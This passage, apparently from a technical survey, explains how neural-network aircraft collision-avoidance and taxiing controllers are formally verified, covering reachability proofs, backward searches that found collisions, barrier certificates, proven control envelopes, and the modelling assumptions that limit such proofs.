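The proved separation shrank quickly without the assumption of perfect flying. When either aircraft's turn rate could be off by 0.1 degrees per second, it fell to 819 feet. At 0.2 degrees per second it was 475 feet, below the 500-foot limit, so the proof failed. For encounters that begin at the same altitude, the proved separation was still 820 feet even with an error of 0.5 degrees per second.

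Replacing boxes with better-fitting shapes can reduce the number of pieces. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. A star set describes each point as a centre plus a weighted sum of chosen directions, with linear limits on the weights. It can tilt and stretch with the motion, so unlike a box, it can show that an aircraft farther north is also farther east.

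Ten closed-loop properties have been proposed as a counterpart to the ten open-loop ones. Each puts two aircraft on a collision course at the same altitude, with fixed speeds and headings. In the head-on case, both fly at 600 feet per second and start 120,000 feet apart. The controlled aircraft can start anywhere in a region 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long, and the property requires that no near mid-air collision (NMAC) follows. The verification tools NNV and nnenum proved all ten properties.

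Part of the gain came from pairing each set only with its own advisories. If every set can lead to two advisories, this gives 512 sets at the tenth step, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues calculate that combining every set with every advisory would give 781,250. Their properties include side approaches, where Clavière and colleagues had the most trouble, but the speeds and distances differ, so the results are only roughly comparable. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds per property and NNV took about 39 hours.

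The two tools sometimes computed different flights. When the intruder overtakes from behind, their simulated positions differed in one coordinate by 243 feet on average and by more than 1,000 feet at worst. The team suspected differences in the solvers or in how each tool implements the equations of motion. Both tools found the aircraft safe, but a discrepancy that large suggests that at least one was not following the intended model very closely.

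### Searching backwards from a collision

All of these proofs fix the speeds of both aircraft. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to cover the full operating range, with the controlled aircraft at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, the intruder at 0 to 1,200, and any headings. They used backward reachability, which starts from the unsafe states and works out which earlier states could lead to them. If every backward path ends before reaching a valid starting state, no collision is possible. A backward search skips the great majority of encounters, in which the aircraft never come close.

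A neural network cannot be run backwards, from output to input, so Bak and Tran rounded the state before it entered the network, at first to steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. Each combination of rounded values produces one advisory, so the tool can run the network on each combination instead of analyzing its layers.

1. Divide the NMAC states into 1,267,200 pieces, by position, speeds, heading, latest advisory and whether the vertical gap is changing.
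2. For each piece, undo one second of motion under the latest advisory. In their model this step is exact.
3. Among the resulting states, keep those for which the network would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range and therefore a valid start.

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed such encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. The conditions favoured the controller, with perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that never manoeuvred.

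In one case, a fast intruder comes into range and the network immediately commands a turn, but the controlled aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the network turns the aircraft back into the path and causes the collision. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before impact, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its bearing jumps from −π to π. Both values represent the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision.

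Researchers had spent about five years proving open-loop properties of these networks, and the collisions do not show that any of those proofs was wrong, because none of the properties required the aircraft to avoid a collision. Property φ₃, for example, forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead, but a turn in either direction satisfies it. The ten closed-loop proofs can also stand, since they cover only ten combinations of speeds and headings and assume an update every two seconds instead of every second. Bak and Tran searched the networks, so their result leaves open whether the lookup table has the same faults.

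Simulations had already shown that aircraft using these networks sometimes collide, but they included sensor errors and manoeuvring intruders, so it was unclear how many of the collisions the controller caused. Bak and Tran removed the sensor errors and the manoeuvres and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch produced about 17 collisions, mostly between a slow controlled aircraft and a fast intruder. In those 150 million encounters, the controlled aircraft never collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, a batch produced 0.07 collisions on average.

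They did prove the rounded controller safe against every intruder in the model for a narrower range of speeds, with the controlled aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Few uncrewed aircraft reach those speeds, which are close to the speed of sound. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, there were collisions again.

Even this proof applies only to the rounded controller, not to the original networks. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and at these speeds two aircraft flying toward each other can pass through the NMAC zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The gaps between checks don't invalidate the collisions they found, because those occurred at checked moments.

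### The closed-loop competition

Closed-loop tools have their own annual competition, part of the ARCH workshop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks were the same in 2025, when NNV also took part (*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025). The verdicts hardly changed between the two years, although JuliaReach became much faster on several problems. The table covers the problems that involve aircraft or spacecraft.

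| Problem | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Settle near a target altitude within 5 s | Proved by CORA in 33 s and by CROWN-Reach in 58 min; unknown for JuliaReach |
| Attitude of a rigid body | Avoid a set of orientations and rotation rates for 3 s | Proved by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Vertical collision avoidance | Stay more than 100 ft above or below the intruder for 10 s | Proved for slow descents, refuted for fast ones |
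| Aeroplane | Keep sideways position and three angles within limits for 2 s | Refuted by CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach |
| Spacecraft docking | Keep below a speed limit that depends on distance, for 40 s | Unknown for CORA and JuliaReach |

The aeroplane's property was easy to refute, because the aircraft breaks its limits within 0.7 seconds when every variable starts at its highest allowed value. Proving the quadrotor's property required a more precise computation. JuliaReach could prove it only after shrinking each range of starting values by a factor of 100, while CROWN-Reach proved it for the full ranges by splitting them into 1,024 pieces.

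The docking controller is the only one in the table that came from reinforcement learning, and its verification problem remains unsolved. Simulated dockings show no obvious problems, but CORA's reachable set grows too large to be useful, and JuliaReach could prove the property for only half the range of starting velocities. The spacecraft's motion is comparatively simple. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, which is a curved function of position and velocity and therefore hard to check with flat-sided sets.

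The collision avoidance results depend on how the pilot responds. The controlled aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending at 19.5, 22.5, 25.5 or 28.5 feet per second. A pilot can follow most advisories with any of three accelerations, and the full requirement covers every choice. The tools were tested on two simpler cases, in which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the least helpful one. In the first case, they proved the two slowest descents safe. In the second, CORA and CROWN-Reach could prove only the slowest descent safe and found violations for the other three.

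The violations at 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second come from the requirement more than from the network. An aircraft 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second will be 108.9 feet above it after one second and 99.5 feet after two, even if it immediately accelerates upward at a third of g, the strongest response in the model. No controller could meet the requirement from there. The aircraft would still have 23 seconds before losing horizontal separation, so this would not be an NMAC. A property can be refuted because the requirement was badly chosen, as happened with φ₂ in open-loop verification.

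Small changes to the model can also reverse the result. immrax assumes that the network reacts continuously, while the other three tools assume that the controller holds each command until the next update. On a pendulum benchmark, immrax found a violation of a property that the other tools proved. Both results can be correct because the tools analyzed different models of the control loop.

The controllers in the competition are small, with fewer than a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers, whereas the open-loop competition includes far larger networks. Network size matters less here than the number of updates, because each update can add error to the boxes. In one of the hardest benchmarks, the controller balances a pole on a cart for 10 seconds and updates every 0.02 seconds, which makes 500 steps. CORA completed the proof, but only after cutting each starting range to 40% of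 its length. At the MonoRace drone's 500 updates a second, a proof covering five seconds of flight would take 2,500 steps.

### Why "not proved" does not mean "unsafe"

Faster computers and better sets will not remove every "unknown". An aircraft that follows changing advisories is a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. Reachability for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine for every such system whether it can reach an unsafe state. Even fairly simple hybrid systems can simulate a computer, with the continuous variables as memory and the switches as instructions. If the unsafe state represents the end of a program, an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Clavière and colleagues point out that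 the difficulty comes with nonlinear motion, whatever the controller.

Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but proofs about particular systems are still possible, as the results above show. If the motion is linear, the network uses ReLU units and the number of updates is limited, a tool can even compute the exact reachable set, although this takes a lot of computation when the starting set is large. For nonlinear motion in general, a sound tool that always stops must sometimes return "unknown".

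An "unknown" can therefore mean that the controller is unsafe or that the boxes were too coarse, as in the worked example. Irfan and colleagues noted that when their proof failed at 0.2 degrees per second, the collisions in their reachable set could have come entirely from over-approximation. To find out, one can split the boxes further or look for a real collision. CORA first simulates random flights. If one violates the property, CORA recomputes that flight with sets, because an ordinary simulation has rounding errors and does not count as proof.

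Bak and Tran combine the two approaches. Whenever a collision found with the rounded controller doesn't occur with the original, their method halves the size of the rounding steps and searches again. They show that in theory this always ends, either with a real collision of the original controller or with a proof that the rounded one is safe. This doesn't contradict undecidability, because the second outcome is not a proof about the original. They suggest that rounding could also be attractive for certification. An aircraft that flew with the rounded controller would be using the same controller that the proof covers, though it would usually perform slightly worse.

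## Proofs that hold for flights of any length

The reachability proofs in the previous section cover only a fixed number of updates. That may be enough for a single encounter, but an aircraft can fly for hours and meet many other aircraft, and some intruders approach so slowly that the encounter has no obvious end. Mitsch argues in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that over-approximation limits such proofs to seconds in practice. This estimate is a little pessimistic for collision avoidance, where some of the proofs above cover longer encounters.

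A proof can cover flights of any length by using an invariant, which is a set of states that includes every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system cannot leave once inside. It is enough to show that one update and the motion that follows never take the aircraft out of the set, because the same reasoning then applies to every later update.

The controller from the previous section's worked example, which always flies away from the intruder's height at 25 feet per second, has a very simple invariant. Let z again be our aircraft's height above the intruder and s the number of seconds until the two lose horizontal separation, and take all the states with

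|z| + 25s ≥ 100.

The encounter starts with s = 4, so every starting state is in the set. The unsafe states have s = 0 and |z| below 100, so none of them is in the set. Every second, |z| grows by 25 and 25s shrinks by 25, so |z| + 25s never changes and the aircraft can't leave the set. This proves the controller safe without splitting any boxes, though finding the inequality is the hard part. The same argument works if the encounter starts 4,000 seconds before the aircraft meet.

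### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant by a function B that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside it. Suppose the state x of the controlled aircraft changes at the rate f(x, π(x)), where π is the policy. The conditions are

B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state,

B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state,

∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ 0 for every state.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes during flight. Since B never increases, a flight that starts with B at or below zero can't reach an unsafe state. In the example, B = 100 − |z| − 25s. For a controller that acts once a second, the condition can instead be that B is no higher at each update than at the one before, but then a separate argument has to cover the motion between updates.

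For systems with more variables, researchers often train a neural network, called a neural certificate, to serve as B. The training procedure samples states and penalises the network wherever a condition fails. The network is only a candidate until a verifier confirms that the conditions hold for all states. Any counterexamples the verifier finds go into the training data, and some methods adjust the controller at the same time.

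Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, did this for a controller that came from reinforcement learning. Their case was a spacecraft, not an aircraft. They wanted to prove that it would reach its destination as well as stay safe, because a spacecraft that never moved could satisfy a barrier certificate. They therefore combined the barrier with a Lyapunov function, which works like a store of energy that drains until the system reaches its goal. Their certificate V has two thresholds, β and a higher one α, and a minimum drop ε > 0:

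V(x) ≤ β for every starting state,

V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state,

V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))) ≥ ε for every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

Here f gives the state at the next time step. V starts at or below β and falls with every step, so it can't reach α before the spacecraft reaches the goal. If V has a lower bound, it can't fall forever, so the spacecraft must eventually reach the goal. For example, if β = 1, the lower bound is 0 and ε = 0.01, the spacecraft arrives within 100 steps.

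Mandal and colleagues made the certificate easier to learn by fixing its values in advance inside the goal and the unsafe region, so the second condition holds automatically. For larger state spaces, they trained several certificates that work in sequence. They verified certificates for reaching the destination and for obeying a speed limit that is a curved function of the state. CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown" for this kind of speed limit in the docking benchmark. The model moves in discrete time steps, so the proof doesn't cover the time between them.

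Certificates scale poorly with the number of state variables. Ten sample values per variable make 10,000 states for four variables and 10 billion for ten. Verification is also harder than usual because the third condition contains two copies of V, with the controller and the equations of motion between them. Mandal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both networks small. Less has been verified in continuous time. Teuber and colleagues reported in 2024 that nobody had verified learned certificates in that setting for anything beyond simple linear controllers.

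### A control envelope for one encounter

The alternative is to derive the invariant from the equations of motion, before any network is involved. A control envelope specifies which commands a controller may give in each state. A single proof shows that every controller that keeps to the permitted commands is safe. The remaining step is to prove that the network always chooses a permitted command. An open-loop verifier can check this because it is a statement about inputs and outputs.

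Suppose our aircraft and an intruder are flying level at the same height, straight towards each other. After a "climb" advisory, our aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s², about a quarter of g, until it is climbing at 25 feet per second. This is the minimum response that the ACAS X designers assume for an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. To avoid an NMAC, our aircraft has to gain 100 feet before the horizontal distance between the two falls to 500 feet.

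- It takes 25/8 = 3.1 seconds to reach the full rate of climb, and in that time the aircraft gains 39 feet.
- The other 61 feet take 61/25 = 2.4 seconds.

The climb must therefore begin about 5.6 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The head-on pair in the first section close at 852 feet per second, so they must be at least 5,240 feet apart when the climb begins.

More generally, let t be the time until horizontal separation is lost, v our vertical speed and h the height of the intruder above us. If there is time to reach the full rate of climb, the envelope permits "climb" when

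25t − (25 − v)²/16 − h > 100.

The left side of the inequality is the vertical gap the aircraft will have when they lose horizontal separation. Six seconds before that, in level flight, it is 110.9 feet. One second into the climb, our aircraft has gained 4 feet and is rising at 8 feet per second, and the formula again gives 110.9 feet. The predicted gap stays the same as long as the pilot complies and grows if the pilot climbs harder, so the inequality defines an invariant for an aircraft following the advisory.

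The envelope must also define when the controller may do nothing. If advisories come once a second, the controller can safely withhold one only if "climb" will still be permitted a second later. In this encounter, the last safe moment to do so is about 6.6 seconds before separation is lost. Until then the controller may wait or climb early, and training can favour whichever option gives fewer alerts or a smoother ride.

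### Comparing the ACAS X tables with a proven envelope

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved envelopes of this kind for the vertical advisories of ACAS X. They used differential dynamic logic, which can express programs that mix a computer's decisions with differential equations. In outline, the simplest theorem says

(start ∧ safe) → [((keep advisory ∪ (new advisory; ?safe)); any acceleration; motion)*] no NMAC,

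where ∪ means "either of these" and ?safe lets a run continue only if the new advisory lies in the proven safe region. The pilot may choose any acceleration that at least meets the advisory.

The theorem describes a head-on encounter seen from the side, but it covers other angles too. If neither aircraft turns or changes its horizontal speed, the intruder's horizontal path relative to ours is a straight line whose closest point is n feet from us. Along that line, the collision zone extends √(500² − n²) feet to either side of that point, so a path that passes at 300 feet is equivalent to a head-on encounter with a zone of 400 feet instead of 500.

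Jeannin and colleagues defined the safe region in two ways. The first definition refers to every future moment, which made safety easier to prove. The second is a set of plain inequalities, like the one above, that a computer can evaluate quickly. They proved the two equivalent in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover. According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the ACAS X proof took hundreds of hours of human work, and a newer method can derive the plain inequalities automatically. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the theorem as a test case to show how a safety proof can carry over from one version of a model to another.

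The inequalities allowed the ACAS X table to be checked without simulating any flights. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked all 648.6 billion points of run 13, a development version. When the pilot took three seconds to respond, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples, where the table's advisory was outside the safe region although another advisory was inside it. The other 97.7% include points where no advisory could be proved safe, so 97.7% is not the share of safe advice. The 2016 paper checked only the 196 billion points with no advisory already in force and again found about 15 billion counterexamples, or about 8%.

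In one case, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they meet in 20 seconds. Our aircraft is climbing at 33 feet per second, and the intruder, 600 feet higher, is descending at 25. If both kept their vertical speeds, they would pass 560 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". Our aircraft levels off about 68 feet above its starting height, the intruder comes down to 100 feet above that height, and they pass 32 feet apart, which is an NMAC. The ACAS X team had found the same fault in simulations and was already working on it. For a similar case, Jeannin and colleagues traced the advice mainly to a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet.

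Most of the disagreements were less serious. To avoid disturbing pilots, ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. The strict envelope doesn't allow for this, because it requires every advisory to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, and the ACAS X designers regarded many of the counterexamples as false alarms. Jeannin and colleagues responded with a second proven region, for advisories that are safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. By this standard there were between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the delays and accelerations they assumed. In one of these, an intruder 300 feet above us is descending at 3,000 feet per minute, and the table's advisory is to maintain our descent. The strongest descent that ACAS X can order is 2,500 feet per minute, which doesn't take us out of the intruder's way in time, whereas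 "Do not descend" would have worked.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a test rather than a verification because it covers only the points in the table. Between points, ACAS X interpolates the scores, so an advisory can have the highest score there without having it at either neighbouring point. Suppose "climb" scores 10 and 0 at two neighbouring points, "descend" scores 0 and 10, and "level off" scores 6 at both. Halfway between them, "level off" scores 6 and the other two score 5. The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes to the scores in flight, for example near the ground.

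### From the envelope to the network

Teuber and colleagues developed a method called VerSAILLE that transfers the proof of an envelope to a network.

1. Start with an envelope that somebody has proved safe, and with the invariant from that proof.
2. Turn the envelope into a formula that says whether a given command is permitted in a given state. An existing tool, ModelPlex, does this. The same formula can serve as a monitor in flight.
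3. Search for a state inside the invariant in which the network gives a command that is not permitted.
4. If there is none, everything the network does is something the envelope allows, so the safety proof applies to the network as well, with no time limit.

To make the last step rigorous, they write the network as a program in differential dynamic logic and prove that the substitution preserves safety. The search in step 3 is an ordinary open-loop problem, but the property it checks comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion, unlike φ₁ to φ₁₀, which people had to think up one by one.

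Existing verifiers accept only linear conditions in a fixed format, but such a property contains squares and products, like (25 − v)² above, and combines many cases with "and" and "or". Mosaic, the second half of the method, translates between the property and the format the verifiers accept.

1. Enclose every curved boundary between straight pieces.
2. Cut the input space into regions, each with a single linear query. For the collision avoidance networks, a simple expansion of all the cases could have produced up to 39 trillion queries. Mosaic produced about 19,000.
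3. Run an existing verifier, nnenum, on each query and collect every region that contains counterexamples.
4. The network is linear within each of these regions, so replace it with its linear formula and check the original curved condition exactly. This removes the false alarms that the straight pieces introduced.

Because of the final check, Mosaic is complete as well as sound for ReLU networks.

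Teuber and colleagues applied the method to the VCAS networks. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLU units. Their analysis covered every intruder in level flight within 8,000 feet vertically, with our aircraft climbing or descending at up to 100 feet per second and between 6 and 40 seconds to go.

| Previous advisory | Result | Run time | First counterexample | Regions with counterexamples |
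|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 0.35 h | – | – |
| Do not descend | Proved | 0.28 h | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.45 h | 0.04 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.18 h | 0.08 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 | Refuted | 4.05 h | 0.97 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 | Refuted | 4.89 h | 0.36 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 | Refuted | 3.66 h | 1.39 h | 5,259 |
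| Strengthen climb to 2,500 | Refuted | 4.45 h | 0.53 h | 7,846 |

These are times on a laptop processor. The proof for "do not climb" succeeded only because of the exact check at the end of Mosaic. Both proofs assume the intruder flies level. A partial search with climbing and descending intruders found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

Some of the counterexamples are clearly dangerous. In one, the network's advisory changes from a climb at 1,500 feet per minute to a descent at the same rate, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. But any advisory outside the envelope counts as a counterexample, even if it doesn't lead to an NMAC. The envelope comes from Jeannin and colleagues' strict theorem, so a network that issues a mild advisory first and strengthens it later would violate it, as the table did.

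The two proofs cover every advisory except "clear of conflict", which the strict theorem doesn't handle. They show that the network's instructions are safe when it gives them, but not that it gives them in time.

In another experiment, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of its input space, because certain unlikely winds could make it fail. They discovered this only through verification. This is an example of the problem with average rewards described in the first section.

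### Finding an envelope and trusting its equations

VerSAILLE needs a proven envelope to start from. For two aircraft on straight paths, school mechanics is enough to derive much of the envelope. An envelope for the MonoRace drone would have to define the positions, speeds and attitudes from which it can still get through the next gate, which looks much harder to derive. Mitsch sketches a framework in which software would fill in the missing parts of an incomplete envelope, partly by analysing the network, but he reports no results yet. Teuber and colleagues see a different bottleneck. Too few learned controllers are safe for unlimited time, and a proof of safety cannot succeed for a controller that isn't.

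The result also depends on every simplification in the equations. The figure of 5.6 seconds in the worked encounter is correct only if the pilot responds at once, as the strict theorem requires. The ACAS X designers allow up to 5 seconds for the response, which would raise the total to 10.6 seconds. In their 2015 comparison, Jeannin and colleagues also let the pilot accelerate the wrong way at a third of g during a three-second delay. When the pilot began to comply, our aircraft would then be descending at 32 feet per second, and it would need about 17 seconds in all to get 100 feet above its original height. At 852 feet per second, the climb advisory would have to come about 15,100 feet away instead of 5,240.

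Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight paths in their model by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time, so ACAS X should at least handle that case. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover an intruder that turns or reacts. If the intruder in our encounter began the same climb at the same moment, the two aircraft would gain no vertical separation, however early the advisory came.

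## What the model of the aircraft and its surroundings must contain

Every closed-loop proof has gaps because it covers only the flights that its model describes correctly. Jeannin and colleagues' theorem, for example, does not cover an intruder that turns.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, write one step of such a model as

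next(s) = { s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E, ξ ∈ Ξ }.

Here, s is the state, F describes how the aircraft moves without control, u is the controller, B determines which state variables its commands affect, and δ is the length of the step. The set E contains disturbances that push the aircraft off its predicted path, such as gusts. The set Ξ contains conditions that affect the sensor reading h, such as light and weather. The result is a set of next states because the proof must cover every combination of these disturbances and conditions.

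The model also needs a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a time limit. Anything missing from E or Ξ can't happen in the model, so the proof doesn't cover it. In Akinwande and colleagues' model of an aircraft taxiing along a runway, the aircraft moves at exactly 5 metres per second and E contains only zero, so the model includes no gusts or slippery patches.

### What to write down

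The head-on encounter from the previous section shows how much each entry can matter. Our aircraft begins its climb 5.6 seconds before the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. The model predicts a vertical gap of 101 feet when they lose it, one foot more than necessary. The table shows the recalculated gap after changing one entry at a time.

| Entry | In the model | In the flight | Vertical gap |
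|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | Our aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 ft/s² | It manages 4 ft/s² | 63 ft |
| Actuator and performance limits | It can climb at 25 ft/s | It can climb at only 20 ft/s | 87 ft |
| Delay and update rate | The advisory comes on time | It comes one second late | 76 ft |
| Wind | The air is still | Our aircraft is in a downdraught of 5 ft/s | 73 ft |
| Sensor error | The intruder's reported height is exact | The intruder is 50 ft higher | 51 ft |
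| Failures | There are none | A loss of power leaves our aircraft unable to climb | 0 ft |
| Other aircraft | The intruder stays level | It climbs at 10 ft/s | 45 ft |
| Pilot response | The pilot responds at once | The pilot takes 5 seconds | 1 ft |
| Operational design domain | There is one intruder | A second one is flying 150 ft above the first | 49 ft from the second |

Every row ends in an NMAC, and few require anything unusual. Older transponders report height in steps of 100 feet, so the reported height can be off by 50 feet even when all the equipment is working properly.

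A model can allow for such errors by using ranges instead of single values, but then the aircraft has to manoeuvre earlier. If the model allows for the weaker climb, the late advisory, the downdraught, the height error and the climbing intruder all at once, our aircraft at its full rate of climb gains only 20 − 5 − 10 = 5 feet per second on the intruder. The proof then needs 39 seconds instead of 5.6, so the advisory must be due when the aircraft are about 33,700 feet apart instead of 5,240.

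Some entries can't be reduced to a number or a range. Equations of motion are accurate only within certain limits, so those that fit an aircraft at cruising speed may be inaccurate close to a stall. Each way the aircraft can fail also needs its own equations, and the failure can happen at any update. Three possible failures over 20 updates add 60 cases to every starting box, even if at most one failure occurs.

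Whether the model must include wind depends on the property being verified. A steady wind that carries two aircraft along equally doesn't change the distance between them, so a collision avoidance proof can leave it out. A proof about landing has to include it because the runway doesn't move with the air.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which a system is designed to operate. It includes assumptions about the number of intruders, the range of speeds, the weather and the hours of daylight. A narrower domain makes the proof easier, but somebody then has to make sure the aircraft stays inside it.

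### Three ways to model other traffic

Nearly all the collision avoidance proofs in the previous two sections assume that the intruder holds its course and speed. This keeps the calculation small, because the intruder's current position, course and speed then determine its whole path. But the assumption may be least reliable when the two aircraft are on a collision course, because a pilot who notices the other aircraft has good reason to turn.

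The model can instead let the intruder make any manoeuvre within stated bounds. In the head-on encounter, suppose the intruder can instantly reach any climb rate up to some maximum. The table shows how early our aircraft must begin its own climb.

| Intruder's maximum rate of climb | Time needed | Distance when the climb begins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ft/s | 5.6 s | 5,240 ft |
| 10 ft/s | 9.3 s | 8,400 ft |
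| 20 ft/s | 27.8 s | 24,200 ft |
| 24 ft/s | 139 s | 119,000 ft |
| 25 ft/s | No time is enough | – |

If the intruder can climb at 24 feet per second, our aircraft would have to begin its climb at almost twice the 60,760-foot range of ACAS Xu. At 25 feet per second, the intruder can match our climb, as in the previous section, and the bounds would let it match a descent too. No controller could pass this test, so we would learn nothing about the network from a failed proof. Even narrow bounds can make a proof fail, as small turn-rate errors did for Irfan and colleagues.

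Worst-case bounds treat an intruder that shadows our every move as seriously as one that flies straight on. A probability distribution can give the first much less weight. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which led the technical development of ACAS X, fitted such distributions to radar tracks of aircraft over the United States. Its encounter models first draw the starting conditions, such as the altitude band, speed, turn rate and vertical rate. They then draw changes in the aircraft's motion step by step, with probabilities that depend on the current values. In outline, the probability of a track is

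P(x₀) · P(x₁ | x₀) · P(x₂ | x₁) · …

The uncorrelated model generates the two aircraft's tracks independently, as if neither were reacting to the other. The correlated model generates them together, because air traffic control may already be steering the aircraft apart.

With a model like this, the result is a probability of an NMAC that depends on the mix of encounters. In Bak and Tran's simulations, the ACAS Xu networks had about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, but only 0.07 per 1.5 million when the aircraft were also closing vertically. If 1% of encounters were of the first kind and the rest of the second, there would be about 0.24 collisions per 1.5 million. If 10% were of the first kind, the same networks would have about 1.8, more than seven times as many.

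Radar tracks also describe past traffic, so they contain few delivery drones, and a radar that sweeps every 5 to 12 seconds can miss a brief, sharp manoeuvre. An encounter model is therefore good for estimating how a system will perform in familiar airspace, but it can't show that a dangerous manoeuvre won't happen.

A compromise is to prove safety within moderate bounds, such as an intruder climbing at no more than 10 feet per second, and use recorded traffic to estimate how often real aircraft exceed them. The proof then covers most encounters without requiring the controller to handle those where safety is impossible. A later section discusses how to combine the proof and the estimate into a total risk.

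### Cameras and the taxiing network TaxiNet

Cameras are the hardest part of the model because no equation gives all the images that a runway can produce, whereas an intruder's motion follows known physics. For landing, researchers have modelled the geometry of the camera and the runway, but *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) argues that models built for one specific vision system do not generalise.

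Most work on this problem uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. The network takes an image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller then turns these two estimates into a steering angle. Research groups have used different versions of the network and different requirements, so their results are not directly comparable.

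In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for failures. They varied the starting position and heading, the clouds, the rain and the time of day, and ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. It did so in only 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway.

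When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every failure they retested disappeared, so the network's estimates had caused those failures. The network did badly in the early morning and where another runway crossed the one in use. It also performed erratically on clear afternoons. They suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which appears in the camera image shortly after noon, and confirmed this by switching off shadows in the simulator.

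Retraining on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%, but the aircraft still left the runway in 3.9% of runs. A version trained on a more even spread of conditions succeeded in 83% of runs and left the runway in 0.6%, but it still failed at the crossing. This falsification could not prove the controller safe, but it showed what a model of the camera would have to include.

### An image generator inside the proof

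*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaces the camera with a second neural network. The lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.

1. Train a generator to turn a position, a heading and two extra numbers into a picture of the runway. The extra numbers account for differences between pictures taken at the same position and heading, such as where the dashes of the centreline appear.
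2. Connect its output to the input of the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs, whereas the taxiing network alone has 128, one for each pixel of a very small grey image.
3. Divide the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, and bound the steering angles that the combined network can produce in each.
4. Work out which cells the aircraft can enter next, as in other closed-loop proofs.

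A proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the initial heading error is reasonably small. If that error is at most 10 degrees, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

The proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen limits of its inputs. To check how well those pictures represent the training images, Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the nearest picture the generator could make. This was how they found that another generator drew only the gaps between the dashes. However, all the training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a simulator, and the team left other weather and times of day to future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover the shadows and early-morning light that caused many of the failures above.

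The model also leaves out camera noise. *SAVER*, a sampling-based study from 2024, used the same steering law but added random noise to every pixel. It found that an aircraft starting 5 metres off the centreline did not have at least a 90% likelihood of getting within 1 metre of it after 100 metres of taxiing. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes no such noise and guarantees only a region near the centre.

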